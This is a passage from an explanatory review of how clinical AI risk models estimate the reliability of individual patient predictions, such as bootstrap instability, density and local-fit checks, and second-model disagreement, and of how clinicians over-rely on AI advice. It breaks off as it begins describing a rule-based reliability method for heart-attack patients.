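# Reliability Estimates for Individual Predictions in Clinical AI, and Whether Clinicians Act on Them

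## Why a model that is accurate on average can be wrong about one patient

A clinical risk model uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results or a scan, to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will have a medical event. Many are regression equations, and some newer ones are neural networks. British general practitioners use QRISK3 to estimate a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. A reliability estimate is meant to show how far a clinician can trust a single prediction for an individual patient. It may be a number, an interval, a set of possible answers or a label such as "low confidence".

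Few clinical AI systems report how reliable an individual prediction is. Gray, Page and colleagues (2024), in *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reviewed 130 systems that were in clinical use or open to the public. The most common output, in 68 of them, was a probability alone, and the review cites only six that put a confidence interval around a probability or score. One tool for sleep apnoea gave a risk of 31% with no range, so a clinician could not tell whether the plausible range was 29% to 33%, which would make the figure usable, or 5% to 95%, in which case they should ignore it.

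### What a predicted risk refers to

Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* that a predicted risk is the probability of the event in the group of people who share the patient's values on the model's predictors. Every patient belongs to many such groups, and a model with different predictors would put her in a different group and give her a different risk. This is the reference class problem, and it means that no patient has a single true risk.

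A model can be wrong about one patient in two senses. First, an unlikely outcome may occur, as when a patient given a 2% risk falls ill. This alone doesn't show a fault in the model, because about two in every hundred such patients are expected to fall ill. Second, the predicted risk may be far from the actual frequency of illness among patients who really resemble this one, in which case a clinician who acts on it is relying on a wrong estimate.

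### The usual measures, on 1,000 patients

Suppose a hospital runs a model on 1,000 patients and waits to see who develops the disease. The figures here are made up.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Developed the disease | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 490 |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 270 |
| 30% | 150 | 45 | 105 |
| 70% | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| All | 1,000 | 120 | 880 |

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. It is perfect in this table because the two match in every row. For example, 10 of 500 is 2%, and 30 of 300 is 10%.

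Discrimination is the model's ability to predict higher risks for patients who fall ill than for those who do not. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If each of the 120 patients who fell ill is paired with each of the 880 who did not, the AUROC is the proportion of pairs in which the ill patient had the higher predicted risk, with ties counting half. This model's AUROC is 0.84. A model with no ability to discriminate scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

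Sensitivity and positive predictive value depend on the threshold for calling a patient high risk. If the hospital flags everyone with a predicted risk of 30% or above, it flags 200 patients, of whom 80 fall ill. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the model flags, which is 80 of 120, or 67%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are ill, which is 80 of 200, or 40%. If the hospital lowers the threshold to 10%, sensitivity rises to 92% and positive predictive value drops to 22%, although no patient's predicted risk has changed.

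A model can have a high AUROC and still give inaccurate probabilities. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) examined ADNEX, a model for ovarian tumours, on 894 women. Its AUROC was 0.91, but its predicted risks added up to about 353 cancers, while 434 of the women had cancer. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would not change the AUROC, but no woman would then reach the 10% threshold for advanced surgery.

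Poor calibration changes who gets treated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compared two British models of cardiovascular risk with almost equal AUROCs, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. At a 20% risk threshold, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, while NICE Framingham, which overestimated risk, would select 206.

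### What the averages hide

A well-calibrated model can still give one patient the wrong risk. Suppose that 50 of the 300 people in the 10% row have advanced kidney disease, which the model underweights. Twenty of those 50 fall ill, and so do 10 of the other 250. The row still shows 30 of 300 and every measure above stays the same, but the model gave everyone 10% when the right figure was 40% for the people with kidney disease and 4% for the rest. To rule this out, predicted risks would have to match observed frequencies for every combination of predictor values, which Van Calster and colleagues call practically unachievable in their 2024 paper.

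Barreñada and colleagues measured how much a patient's estimated risk depends on which model the hospital uses. They set aside 100 real patients with ovarian tumours and defined 594 defensible ways to build a model from the same six predictors, varying the algorithm, the handling of missing values, the definitions of the measurements and the hospital that supplied the data. They trained each version 100 times, each time on a new random sample, and applied the resulting 59,400 models to the same 100 patients.

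With samples of 10,000 synthetic patients generated from real records, and a single recipe for building them, the models nearly agreed. The range holding the middle 95% of a patient's predicted risks was 4 percentage points wide on average. When the recipe and the hospital also varied, the average width was 39 points, and for one patient the range covered almost the whole scale. The mean AUROC was 0.93 in both cases. At a 10% risk threshold, an average of 11% of the models would have led to a different decision from the majority's.

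Some of that spread comes from weaker models, since individual AUROCs ranged from 0.83 to 0.98. But the team never varied the six predictors, which would probably have widened the spread. In an older study, *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) similarly calculated that the choice of cardiovascular model could cause 3.8 million people in England to be misclassified as needing a statin. This problem did not show up in the standard performance measures.

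Barreñada and colleagues argue that a hospital can still justify following a model if patients as a whole do better as a result, even when an equally useful model would have led it to treat different patients. But the model's average performance does not guarantee that it will be right about the next patient.

### A reliable 50% and an unreliable 2%

The predicted risk does not measure how reliable the prediction is, so a risk near 0% or 100% can be less reliable than one of 50%. A prediction of 50% may be based on thousands of closely similar patients, half of whom had the event, so that any sensible model developed from any sample would give between 48% and 52%. A prediction of 2% may be based on only a handful of loosely similar patients, and a model developed from another sample might have given 15%.

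*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a man whose estimated risk of prostate cancer is 0.5%, with a 95% uncertainty interval from 0.1% to 10%. If he is 85 and has several other illnesses, he may reasonably decide against a biopsy. A healthy man of 40 with the same figures may want more information before deciding, because a risk as high as 10% would matter to him.

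Reliability can refer to either a predicted risk or the class assigned from it, and anyone building a reliability estimate has to decide which one it measures. *Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction* (Nicora, Rios and colleagues, 2022) defines reliability as the degree of trust that the predicted class, ill or not ill, is correct. In the paper's example, a model gives a patient an 89% probability of a tumour and classes the patient as positive, and a separate assessment gives that classification a reliability of 0.7. By this definition, a well-supported 50% risk estimate has low reliability because a yes-or-no answer at that risk will be wrong half the time, even though the risk estimate itself is sound.

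### Five sources of unreliability

The outcome may be uncertain by nature. Two men of the same age can have the same kind of heart attack, the same test results and the same treatment, yet one dies within six months and the other lives. No model that has only those facts can predict which of them will die.

A model can be wrong about one patient because it was trained on too little data. To illustrate this, Riley and colleagues built a model from 500 heart attack patients, 35 of whom died. It gave one patient a 24% risk of death within 30 days, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 58%. The same method gave far more stable estimates when they used data from 40,830 patients.

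The patient may differ from the people the model was trained on. If a hospital's model was trained on people over 40 and a 19-year-old comes in with chest pain, the software will still produce a prediction, usually without marking it as an extrapolation. Nicora and colleagues use the term "density principle" for checking whether a patient is close to the training data. Riley and colleagues add that risk estimates are less certain for people with rare combinations of characteristics, even when the model suits most patients, so this is partly a question of fairness to groups with few members in the data.

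A model can perform badly on a patient even when its training data included many similar patients. For example, an 80-year-old with diabetes and failing kidneys might resemble hundreds of training patients, many of whom the model got wrong. Clinicians can check for this using local fit, which is the model's accuracy on the training patients most like this one. Schulam and Saria (2019) warned in *Can You Trust This Prediction?* that a model with low average error can still make large errors on individual predictions. In 2020, MIT News reported in *Technique reveals whether models of patient risk are accurate* that GRACE, a common heart-attack risk score, did no better than chance for the 1% of patients with the least reliable predictions.

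Finally, the inputs may be faulty or missing. For example, a woman in the early stages of sepsis might get a low score because her blood results are not back yet. In *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) warn that a patient without obvious signs of sepsis may score low when more data are missing than usual, and that this score creates a false sense of confidence.

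Statisticians sort these sources into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is the chance that remains even under the best possible model. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing what that best model is, and better data or modelling can reduce it. The two men with heart attacks are an example of aleatoric uncertainty. Thin data, unfamiliar patients and weak regions are epistemic, and so are the modelling choices that changed the ovarian cancer risks so much. Faulty inputs are harder to classify. Nicora and colleagues count noise in the data as aleatoric, while Barreñada and colleagues put differences in measurement under epistemic uncertainty, because hospitals can standardise how they measure. The division also depends on which predictors the model uses, since a new blood test may distinguish two patients whom the old model had to treat as identical.

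The distinction matters for deciding what to do next. *Before the Clinic* (2025), a paper on design principles for healthcare AI, recommends evaluating the patient further when the case itself is ambiguous, and having the model abstain (withhold its prediction) when the problem is the model's own limits.

### From the estimate to the decision

A wrong prediction does harm only if somebody acts on it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the classic definition by Mosier and colleagues, which covers errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alert, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. Errors of omission are more likely when the predicted risk is falsely low, and errors of commission when it is falsely high.

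The effect can be large even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI product. The most experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong, so these figures do not apply directly to a working clinic.

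A more accurate model does not solve this problem. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) points out that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, which leaves clinicians less able to catch the rare failure. Training clinicians in AI is not enough either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that 44 physicians with 20 hours of such training still reasoned worse on written cases when ChatGPT's suggestions contained deliberate errors.

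The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and setting it aside when it is wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both in 46 physicians who answered dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing an AI system's answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians adopted the right answer in 110 of the 171 decisions (64.3%) where they had been wrong and the AI was right. They kept their own right answer in 31 of the 48 decisions (64.6%) where the AI was wrong. In the other 17, the physician gave up a correct answer, which the rise in average accuracy does not show.

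Anyone who builds or buys a reliability estimate therefore needs to check both whether it finds the errors and whether it improves decisions, because it can do one without the other. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians also judged whether the system's citations supported its answer. These judgements were informative, since the system was right on 92.9% of questions with apparent support and 65.8% of those without. But when the system was wrong and a citation seemed to back it, physicians kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 decisions, against 23 of 25 when no citation did. The numbers are small, and the physicians' own judgements determined which group each decision fell into, so the study cannot prove that the citations caused the difference. The result still suggests that a signal which is usually right can make the remaining errors more persuasive.

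Developers first build the reliability estimate from the training data, from clinical knowledge or with a method such as conformal prediction, which turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers. They then test whether the predictions it marks as unreliable are wrong more often. Next, they and the hospital decide whether the system will show the estimate to the clinician, withhold the prediction or send the case to a person. The last step is to measure what clinicians do, since asking them is a poor substitute. In a 2026 pilot study with mostly nurses, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them.

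## Estimating reliability from the training data

A developer who has a model's training data can use it to estimate how reliable a new prediction is. One check is to rebuild the model many times on slightly different data and see how much the patient's predicted risk changes. Another is to see how closely the patient resembles the people in the training data, and how well the model did on the most similar ones. The developer can also compare the prediction with a second model's. Each check misses errors that another would catch.

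### Rebuilding the model on resampled patients

Instability is how much a patient's predicted risk would change if the model were trained on a different sample. A hospital usually has only one sample, so statisticians use the bootstrap to simulate others. A computer picks patients at random from the training data, returning each to the pool before the next pick, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some patients appear two or three times, and about 37% do not appear at all.

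Riley and Collins (2022), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, give this procedure for clinical risk models:

1. Build the model and record its predicted risk for every patient.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample of the same size as the training data.
3. Build a new model from that sample, repeating the original method as exactly as possible, including any automatic choice of predictors.
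4. Use the new model to predict the risk of every patient in the original data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are at least 200 bootstrap models.
6. Compare each patient's bootstrap predictions with the original one.

The range that holds the middle 95% of a patient's bootstrap predictions is the interval a clinician might see next to the risk. A single figure for the patient's instability is the average distance between the bootstrap predictions and the original:

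instability = (|p₁ − p| + |p₂ − p| + … + |p_B − p|) / B

Here p is the original predicted risk, p₁ to p_B are the bootstrap predictions, and B is the number of bootstrap models. If the original risk is 8% and four bootstrap models give 5%, 7%, 10% and 12%, the distances are 3, 1, 2 and 4 points, so the instability is their average, 2.5 points. If there is a treatment threshold, Riley and Collins also calculate a "classification instability index", the share of bootstrap models that put the patient on the other side of the threshold. For a patient with an original risk of 8% and a threshold of 10%, the index is 30% if 60 of 200 models predict a risk of 10% or more.

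Step 3 is easy to get wrong. If software selects seven of 27 predictors and the developer then keeps the same seven in every bootstrap model, the intervals will be too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in that selection.

Riley and Collins ran the procedure on several models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack. About 7% of the patients died. The four models in this table used the same seven predictors.

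| Training data and method | Average instability | Range for some patients |
|---|---|---|
| 40,830 patients, logistic regression | 0.3 points | No patient's instability exceeded about 2 points |
| 752 patients, penalised regression | 1.9 points | Original risk 40%, range 20% to 60% |
| 752 patients, random forest | 4.4 points | Original risk 10%, range 0% to 50% |
| 300 patients, logistic regression | 3.2 points | Original risk 50%, range 10% to 80% |

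Penalised regression shrinks predictor weights to avoid overfitting. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. The forest built on 752 patients was less stable than plain regression built on 300, so the choice of method can matter as much as the number of patients. Random forests often give poorly calibrated risks, and the usual remedy is to hold back some patients' data to correct the predictions. When Riley and Collins tried this, average instability rose to 6.7 points, because fewer patients were left to build the forest and the correction was imprecise.

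A sample can be large enough to estimate the average risk but too small to estimate each individual's risk reliably. In a simulation by Riley and Collins, 385 patients were enough to estimate the overall risk to within 5 percentage points, but individual patients' estimated risks varied widely from one model to the next. Even with 5,000 patients, a person whose true risk was 50% could get an estimate anywhere from about 40% to 60%.

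To calculate an interval for a new patient, the software has to keep all the bootstrap models and run each one. Riley and colleagues note that most published models let users calculate only a single risk, so a hospital that adopts one cannot produce the interval. They ask developers to release the bootstrap models too. For a simple regression, developers only need to release a table of how uncertain the weights are and how they vary together.

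The bootstrap cannot reveal an error that all the models share. In the made-up hospital, patients with advanced kidney disease had a real risk of 40% and a predicted risk of 10%. If the model has no term for kidney disease, none of the bootstrap models has one either. They may all give those patients about 10%, and the narrow interval will look reassuring. Riley and Collins therefore call the range an instability range and avoid "confidence interval", which would suggest that the true risk probably lies inside it. They add that the procedure tests stability only in the population the training data came from.

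### When models of equal accuracy disagree

The bootstrap also keeps the modelling method fixed. Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2020) varied the method in *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models*. They applied 19 techniques, including random forests, neural networks and conventional survival models, to the records of 3.6 million patients at 391 general practices in England. Each model predicted the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and all had an AUROC (also called the C-statistic) of about 0.87.

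The models estimated very different risks for the same patients. Patients with a QRISK3 risk of 9.5% to 10.5% had risks of 2.9% to 9.2% in one random forest and 2.4% to 7.2% in one neural network. QRISK3 put 223,815 patients above a 7.5% threshold, and 57.8% of them would fall below it with another model. *The consistency of machine learning and statistical models in predicting clinical risks* (The BMJ, 2020), the team's summary for doctors, notes that guidelines then recommended considering statins from a ten-year risk of 10%. A patient at exactly 10% on QRISK3 would have qualified, but probably not if the practice had used the random forest.

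Part of this gap came from a mistake in the models. Many patients moved away or died before the ten years were up, and several of the machine learning models counted them as having stayed free of cardiovascular disease, which made everyone's predicted risk too low. But an error that lowers everyone's risk does not explain why a single forest gave patients with nearly equal QRISK3 risks predictions ranging from 2.9% to 9.2%. When Li and colleagues removed the patients with incomplete follow-up, the predicted risks changed in size but varied just as much.

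A bootstrap of QRISK3 alone would have shown none of this, and what it leaves out can be large. In the ovarian tumour experiment by Barreñada and colleagues, the ranges grew about tenfold when the hospital and the modelling choices varied as well as the sample. For the interval to cover those choices, a developer has to vary them in step 3.

### Ensembles and random dropout

Large neural networks take so long to train that 200 refits are often impractical. An ensemble applies the same idea with less computation. The developer trains perhaps five or ten networks on the same task, each from different random starting weights and sometimes on a different resample of the patients. The spread of their predictions for one patient is the reliability estimate.

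Random dropout needs only one network. During training, the software switches off a random share of the network's units at every step, which helps to prevent overfitting. All the units are normally on for predictions, but to estimate reliability, the developer leaves the random switching on and runs the same patient's data through the network, say, 100 times. Each run uses a slightly different part of the network and gives a slightly different risk. The spread of these risks is a cruder measure than the bootstrap interval because its width depends partly on the share of units the developer chose to switch off.

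Both methods can help to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Nicora and colleagues describe doing this with entropy, a measure of how undecided a probability is. For a risk p it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 0 at a risk of 0% or 100% and reaches its maximum of 1 at 50%. The entropy of the average prediction measures total uncertainty. The average of the networks' separate entropies measures the aleatoric part, and the difference between the two is the epistemic part. Suppose ten networks all give a patient 50%. Total uncertainty is 1, and all of it is aleatoric. If five networks give 10% and five give 90%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 1, but each network's own entropy is only 0.47. The other 0.53 comes from their disagreement. A clinician who saw only the average could not tell these two patients apart.

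Nicora and colleagues cite a network for diabetic eye disease whose developers used dropout to pick out difficult cases for further inspection. Performance on the remaining cases improved substantially. This approach is weaker on unfamiliar cases, because networks trained on the same patients can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. In a comparison on medical records that Nicora and colleagues also cite, ensembles were best at relating uncertainty to errors, but other methods were better at finding patients unlike the training data.

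### Unfamiliar patients and local errors

Nicora and colleagues propose checking for unfamiliar patients and local errors without using the model's own uncertainty. Their density check goes through the predictors one at a time and counts how many of the patient's values lie outside the borders set by the training data:

density reliability = 1 − (predictors outside the border ÷ all predictors)

One check measures the share of a patient's values that fall within the range of the training data. A patient with 2 of 40 values outside that range scores 0.95. The other check is local fit, the model's accuracy on the most similar training patients. The developer sets a minimum for each check, such as 75% local accuracy, and a prediction counts as reliable only if it passes both.

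A simulation compared density and local fit checks with a random forest's uncertainty after one group of cases was moved away from the training data. The forest's uncertainty marked most of the misclassified cases in that group as reliable. Over the whole test set, the AUROC was 0.75 for predictions it marked reliable and 0.72 for the rest, so the label was almost useless. When density and local fit were used instead, the AUROC was 0.86 for predictions marked reliable and 0.64 for the rest.

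They also tested the checks on intensive care records. They trained a random forest on men only to predict death in hospital, then tested it on 2,273 women and 893 men. The model was poor, identifying only 31 of the 478 deaths. The two checks passed 1,424 predictions, all of them correct. Filtering by the forest's own uncertainty instead passed 2,139, including 129 for patients who died after the forest had predicted survival. Ten missed deaths appear in neither the passed nor the flagged group in the published counts, although the paper states that the checks flagged every error. All but eight of the 1,424 patients whose predictions passed the checks survived, so the checks mostly picked out people at very low risk.

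The test was less successful at detecting that the training data included no women. The checks passed 44% of predictions for women and 47% for men. The density formula gives every predictor the same weight, so with 40 predictors, a patient who is completely unlike the training data on one of them still scores 0.975. The formula also ignores combinations of predictors. A 25-year-old patient's age and badly calcified artery may each be within the range of the training data, even if no young person in the data had such an artery.

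A limitation of local fit is that it judges the predicted class, so it will flag even a well-supported risk of 50% as unreliable. A developer who cares about the risk itself could instead compare the average predicted risk of the most similar training patients with the share of them who had the outcome. This requires many similar patients. If 10 out of 100 fell ill, the 95% interval for their true risk would still run from roughly 5% to 18%.

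### Checking without sharing the patients' records

The software at each hospital needs the training records to find similar patients, but privacy rules may not allow it to have them. *RelAI* (Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) replaces the records with two small models. An earlier version of the work, *Evaluation of Predictive Reliability to Foster Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues, 2024), explains how to build them.

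For the density check, the developer trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a patient's data and then tries to reconstruct it. The network is fitted to the training patients, so it should reconstruct similar patients well and unfamiliar ones badly. The software flags a patient if the average squared difference between the original and reconstructed values is above a threshold. Because the network processes all the values together, it can in principle detect unusual combinations that checking one predictor at a time would miss. The sepsis system COMPOSER also rejects unfamiliar cases, but uses a different method.

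For local fit, the developer trains a proxy model, which predicts whether the risk model is likely to be accurate for a given kind of patient:

1. Create artificial patients by adding random noise to the data of real ones.
2. For each artificial patient, find the closest real patients in the training data and calculate how often the risk model classified them correctly.
3. Label the artificial patient "reliable" if that accuracy reaches a chosen threshold, and "unreliable" if it does not.
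4. Train the proxy model to predict these labels.

The hospital then receives the autoencoder and the proxy model, and the training records stay where they are.

On simulated data, the autoencoder flagged 938 of 1,200 cases from outside the training data, or 78%. The team compared the full method with two others by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy in the two classes. Balanced accuracy was 86% for the predictions that RelAI passed and 68% for those it flagged. The older density and local-fit checks gave 78% and 73%, and the forest's own uncertainty gave 77% and 71%.

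The test on real patients is weaker evidence. Peracchio and colleagues trained a model to predict the worsening of multiple sclerosis on 193 people who had waited no more than 500 days for a diagnosis. Of the 202 people in the test set, 165 had waited longer. The team left the length of the wait out of the inputs to both the risk model and the autoencoder, to test whether the autoencoder could still detect that these people were different. They used only the density check, which flagged 140 of the 202. The risk model did considerably better on the 62 who passed. The median wait was 1,476 days among flagged patients and 870 among those who passed.

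But a quarter of the 62 patients who passed had waited less than 563 days, so at least 46 had waited longer than anyone in the training data. That means at most 16 of the 37 patients with waits within the training range passed, and the autoencoder flagged at least 21. It had gone through the 193 training patients 10,000 times, and the team set the threshold at the largest error for any of them. It may have fit those patients so closely that almost any new patient's error exceeded the threshold.

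Flags like these can also fall unevenly across groups. In the 2024 version, all five patients who were not Caucasian were flagged. In the 2025 version, the label was associated with sex, place of residence and eye symptoms. A hospital that withholds flagged predictions would use the model less often for some groups than for others.

### How five methods compare on the same patients

Developers usually test such methods on their own data, which makes the results hard to compare. *Benchmarking Methods for Pointwise Reliability* (Correia, Paredes and colleagues, 2025) compares five of them on one dataset of 4,412 records from a private hospital in Indonesia. A logistic regression predicted whether each patient needed inpatient or outpatient care, with 73% accuracy. The team split the data at random ten times, each time keeping 442 patients for testing, and sorted the predictions into ten bands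 by reliability score.

The best method calculated a reliability score by multiplying three numbers. The first was the number of training patients within a fixed distance of the new patient, divided by nine and capped at 1. The second was the share of those neighbours whose actual care matched the new patient's prediction, and the third was the share for whom the model made the same prediction. If a patient has six neighbours, four whose care matched the prediction and five for whom the model made the same prediction, the score is 6/9 × 4/6 × 5/6, or 0.37.

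These are the average results for outpatient care, the larger class:

| Method | Error rate in the lowest band | Error rate in the highest band | Patients in the highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density and local fit together | 39% | 8% | 25 |
| Number of nearby patients in the predicted class | 33% | 21% | 127 |
| DBSCAN clustering | 28% | 26% | 63 |
| Subtractive clustering | 30% | 24% | 25 |

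The two clustering methods sorted the training patients into groups and rated a prediction as reliable if the patient belonged to a large group. They failed because the groups mixed inpatients and outpatients, which made group size a poor indicator of whether a prediction was right. The fifth method scored each prediction by weighing neighbours who supported it against those who did not. Predictions with higher scores had lower error rates, but almost no patients received a score above 0.5.

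Comparing 8% with 21% overstates the combined method's advantage, because its highest band held far fewer patients. Its top three bands together held about 112 outpatient predictions, close to the 127 in the top band of the method that only counted neighbours, and their error rate was about 16%. On groups of similar size, then, the combined method's error rate was lower by around 5 points instead of 13. For inpatient care, the combined method's highest band had no errors but held only about one patient per split.

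Correia and colleagues studied one simple model at one hospital and did not test what happens when new patients differ from those in the training data. Their results still suggest that a reliability estimate has to take into account the outcomes of similar patients in the training data, not just how many there are.

### Disagreement with a second model

Myers, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models*, wanted a check that a hospital could run on somebody else's risk model, without the training records and without retraining anything. They construct a second estimate of the patient's risk and measure how far it is from the first:

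U = |P(death | ŷ) − ŷ|

U is the unreliability score, ŷ is the risk from the model under test, and P(death | ŷ) is the second estimate, the probability of death for a patient with that predicted risk. Bayes' rule supplies it:

P(death | ŷ) = πβ / (πβ + 1 − π)

Here π is the share of all patients who die, and β is the frequency of the prediction ŷ among patients who die divided by its frequency among those who survive.

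Suppose 7.5% of patients die, the model predicts a 40% risk of death for one patient, and predictions of 40% are three times as common among those who die as among those who survive. The second estimate is 0.075 × 3 / (0.075 × 3 + 0.925), which is about 20%, so U is 0.20. If predictions of 40% were 8.2 times as common among those who die, the second estimate would also be 40% and U would be zero.

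To find β, Myers and colleagues need only the average of each predictor and a measure of how the predictors vary together, calculated separately for the patients who died and those who survived. From these summary statistics they generate at least a million artificial patients for each group, assuming that the predictors follow bell curves. They then run the risk model on these patients and count how often each predicted risk occurs in each group. A developer can publish the statistics without releasing any patient's record.

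The team tested this on GRACE, a score that estimates the risk of death within six months of a heart attack or unstable angina. They used summary statistics from the 13,777 patients whose data was used to develop the original score, and tested the method on 29,286 others, 7.0% of whom died. The second estimate ranked patients as well as GRACE did, with an AUROC of 0.8123 against 0.8124. The 1% of patients with the highest unreliability had U above 0.11. GRACE underestimated their risk of death, and its predictions had larger errors and a lower AUROC for them than for everyone else. According to MIT News, GRACE did no better than chance in this group.

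In the half of patients with higher U, GRACE tended to overestimate risk. A clinician who sees only a high U cannot tell whether the real risk is higher or lower than predicted.

The second estimate depends on the patient only through ŷ, so any two patients with the same predicted risk get the same U. The method can find parts of the risk scale where the model goes wrong, but it cannot tell which of two patients at 30% has the less reliable prediction. This may also explain some of the drop in AUROC, since even a good model would struggle to rank the patients with the least reliable predictions if their predicted risks are similar. The underestimated deaths are better evidence than the drop in AUROC that the model was wrong about these patients. Myers and colleagues also define a version of U that calculates the second estimate from the patient's own predictors, which would distinguish patients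 with the same predicted risk, but they used the version based on ŷ because it is easier to compute.

They compared U with the trust score, which measures whether a patient is closer to training patients in the predicted class or in the other one. The 1% of GRACE predictions with the lowest trust scores had errors about as large as the rest. For a second model, which predicts in-hospital stroke, the AUROC was higher among patients with the lowest trust scores than among the others. When U was used to select the unreliable group, the AUROC for stroke was also lower in that group, though the difference in average error was not statistically significant. The stroke dataset had only 85 strokes among 16,618 patients.

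A prediction with a low U can still be wrong. Both estimates come from the same predictors in the same patients, so they can be similar even when both are wrong. Myers and colleagues advise treating a high U as a reason to gather more information and drawing no conclusion from a low one.

### Whether an interval should change the decision

Suppose a doctor offers treatment to patients with a ten-year risk of 10% or more, and a model estimates a patient's risk at 8%, with an interval from 3% to 20%. The interval crosses the threshold, so it seems it should matter to the treatment decision.

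There is a serious argument that uncertainty about a patient's risk should not change the treatment decision. A 10% treatment threshold implies that the benefit of treating someone who would otherwise have the event is nine times the harm of treating someone who would not. If the harm is 1 unit and the benefit is 9, the expected gain from treating a patient with risk p is 9p − (1 − p), or 10p − 1, which is zero at 10%. Because this gain is linear in p, when a patient's estimated risk is 8%, the possibility that the true risk is higher is offset by the possibility that it is lower, and only the average risk affects the decision.

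A simplified version of the interval, with three possible risks, shows the arithmetic.

| Possible risk | Probability | Gain from treating |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 50% | −0.6 |
| 8% | 25% | −0.2 |
| 16% | 25% | +0.6 |
| Average: 8% | | −0.2 |

Treating this patient loses 0.2 units on average, and so does treating a patient with an interval from 7% to 9% around the same average. If the doctor must decide now whether to treat, the interval makes no difference, and neither patient should have the treatment.

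The argument is correct, but it requires the average risk over all the plausible equations. Most models report the risk from a single fitted equation, which may differ from that average. Riley and colleagues give the example of a man who wants a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer is at least 5%. The fitted equation gives him 5.1%, but the average over the bootstrap models is 4.7%, so he should decline. Averaging can also raise the estimate. If the 8% in the earlier example came from a single equation, and the uncertainty is symmetrical on the log-odds scale that logistic regression uses, the average is about 8.9%. That is still below 10%, but the average could exceed 10% for a patient whose equation gave 9.5% with a similarly wide interval.

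The larger gap in the argument is that doctors often have a third option, which is to order another test, ask a colleague or wait. Riley and colleagues quote Vickers and colleagues, who write that decision analysis "tells us which decision to make for now" but that low confidence in that decision is a reason for further research.

Suppose a further check could show which of the three risks is correct. The doctor would treat the patient only if the risk turned out to be 16%, which has a 25% probability and would bring a gain of 0.6 units. The average gain from checking is therefore 0.15 units, compared with zero for leaving the patient untreated. The check is worth doing if its cost and risks total less than 0.15 units, or 15% of the harm of one unnecessary treatment. For the patient whose interval runs from 7% to 9%, the same check is worth almost nothing, because no likely result would change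 the decision.

Real checks are imperfect. If this one detects 80% of patients whose risk is 16% and wrongly flags 10% of the others, the gain falls from 0.15 to 0.085. A second opinion also has value, calculated the same way, if the colleague has information that the model lacks. The value of waiting depends on how fast harm can occur. A ten-year risk of 8% is less than 1% a year, so a delay of a few months adds little risk. With suspected sepsis, the harm from waiting even a few hours could outweigh the benefit of the information.

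According to Riley and colleagues, Fanconi and colleagues used intervals this way with a model that predicted which cancer patients starting chemotherapy would need acute care. When a patient's interval crossed the 20% threshold, Fanconi's team suggested getting more information before classifying the patient as high or low risk.

This rule is sensible, but the width of the interval does not measure how useful a particular test would be. A patient might have an estimated risk of 8%, with an interval from 7.9% to 8.1% because the model had data on thousands of people like her. A scan that the model does not include might show that two-thirds of those people have a risk of 2% and one-third a risk of 20%. Treating only the second group brings an average gain of 0.33 units, more than twice the value of the perfect check in the earlier example. Conversely, if an interval is wide because the training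 sample was small, another blood test may not narrow it, but building the model from more patients would.

Riley and colleagues consider intervals useful even when they don't change an individual patient's care. If many patients have intervals that cross the threshold, a hospital may decide that the model needs more data before anyone relies on it. Riley and colleagues do not recommend showing the interval to every patient. A statement such as "30 out of 100 people like you" already expresses uncertainty, and a range around the 30 may confuse or worry people without helping them choose.

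## Checking a prediction against clinical knowledge

The bootstrap, ensembles and comparisons with similar patients all rely on the same kind of data as the risk model, so they can miss an error that is present throughout the data. A knowledge check compares a prediction with something clinicians know, such as a guideline or the relation between a risk factor and an outcome. If a model gives a patient in shock a 2% risk of death, a doctor should re-examine the prediction, even if 200 bootstrap models also give about 2%.

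### Six rules for patients with heart attacks

Valente, Henriques and colleagues (2021), in *A New Approach for Interpretability and Reliability in Clinical Risk Prediction*, built a model that produces both a risk and a reliability estimate. It predicts death within 30 days of an acute coronary syndrome, which is a heart attack or unstable angina. They used the records of 1,111 patients from two Portuguese hospitals, 55 of whom died. The method has three steps:

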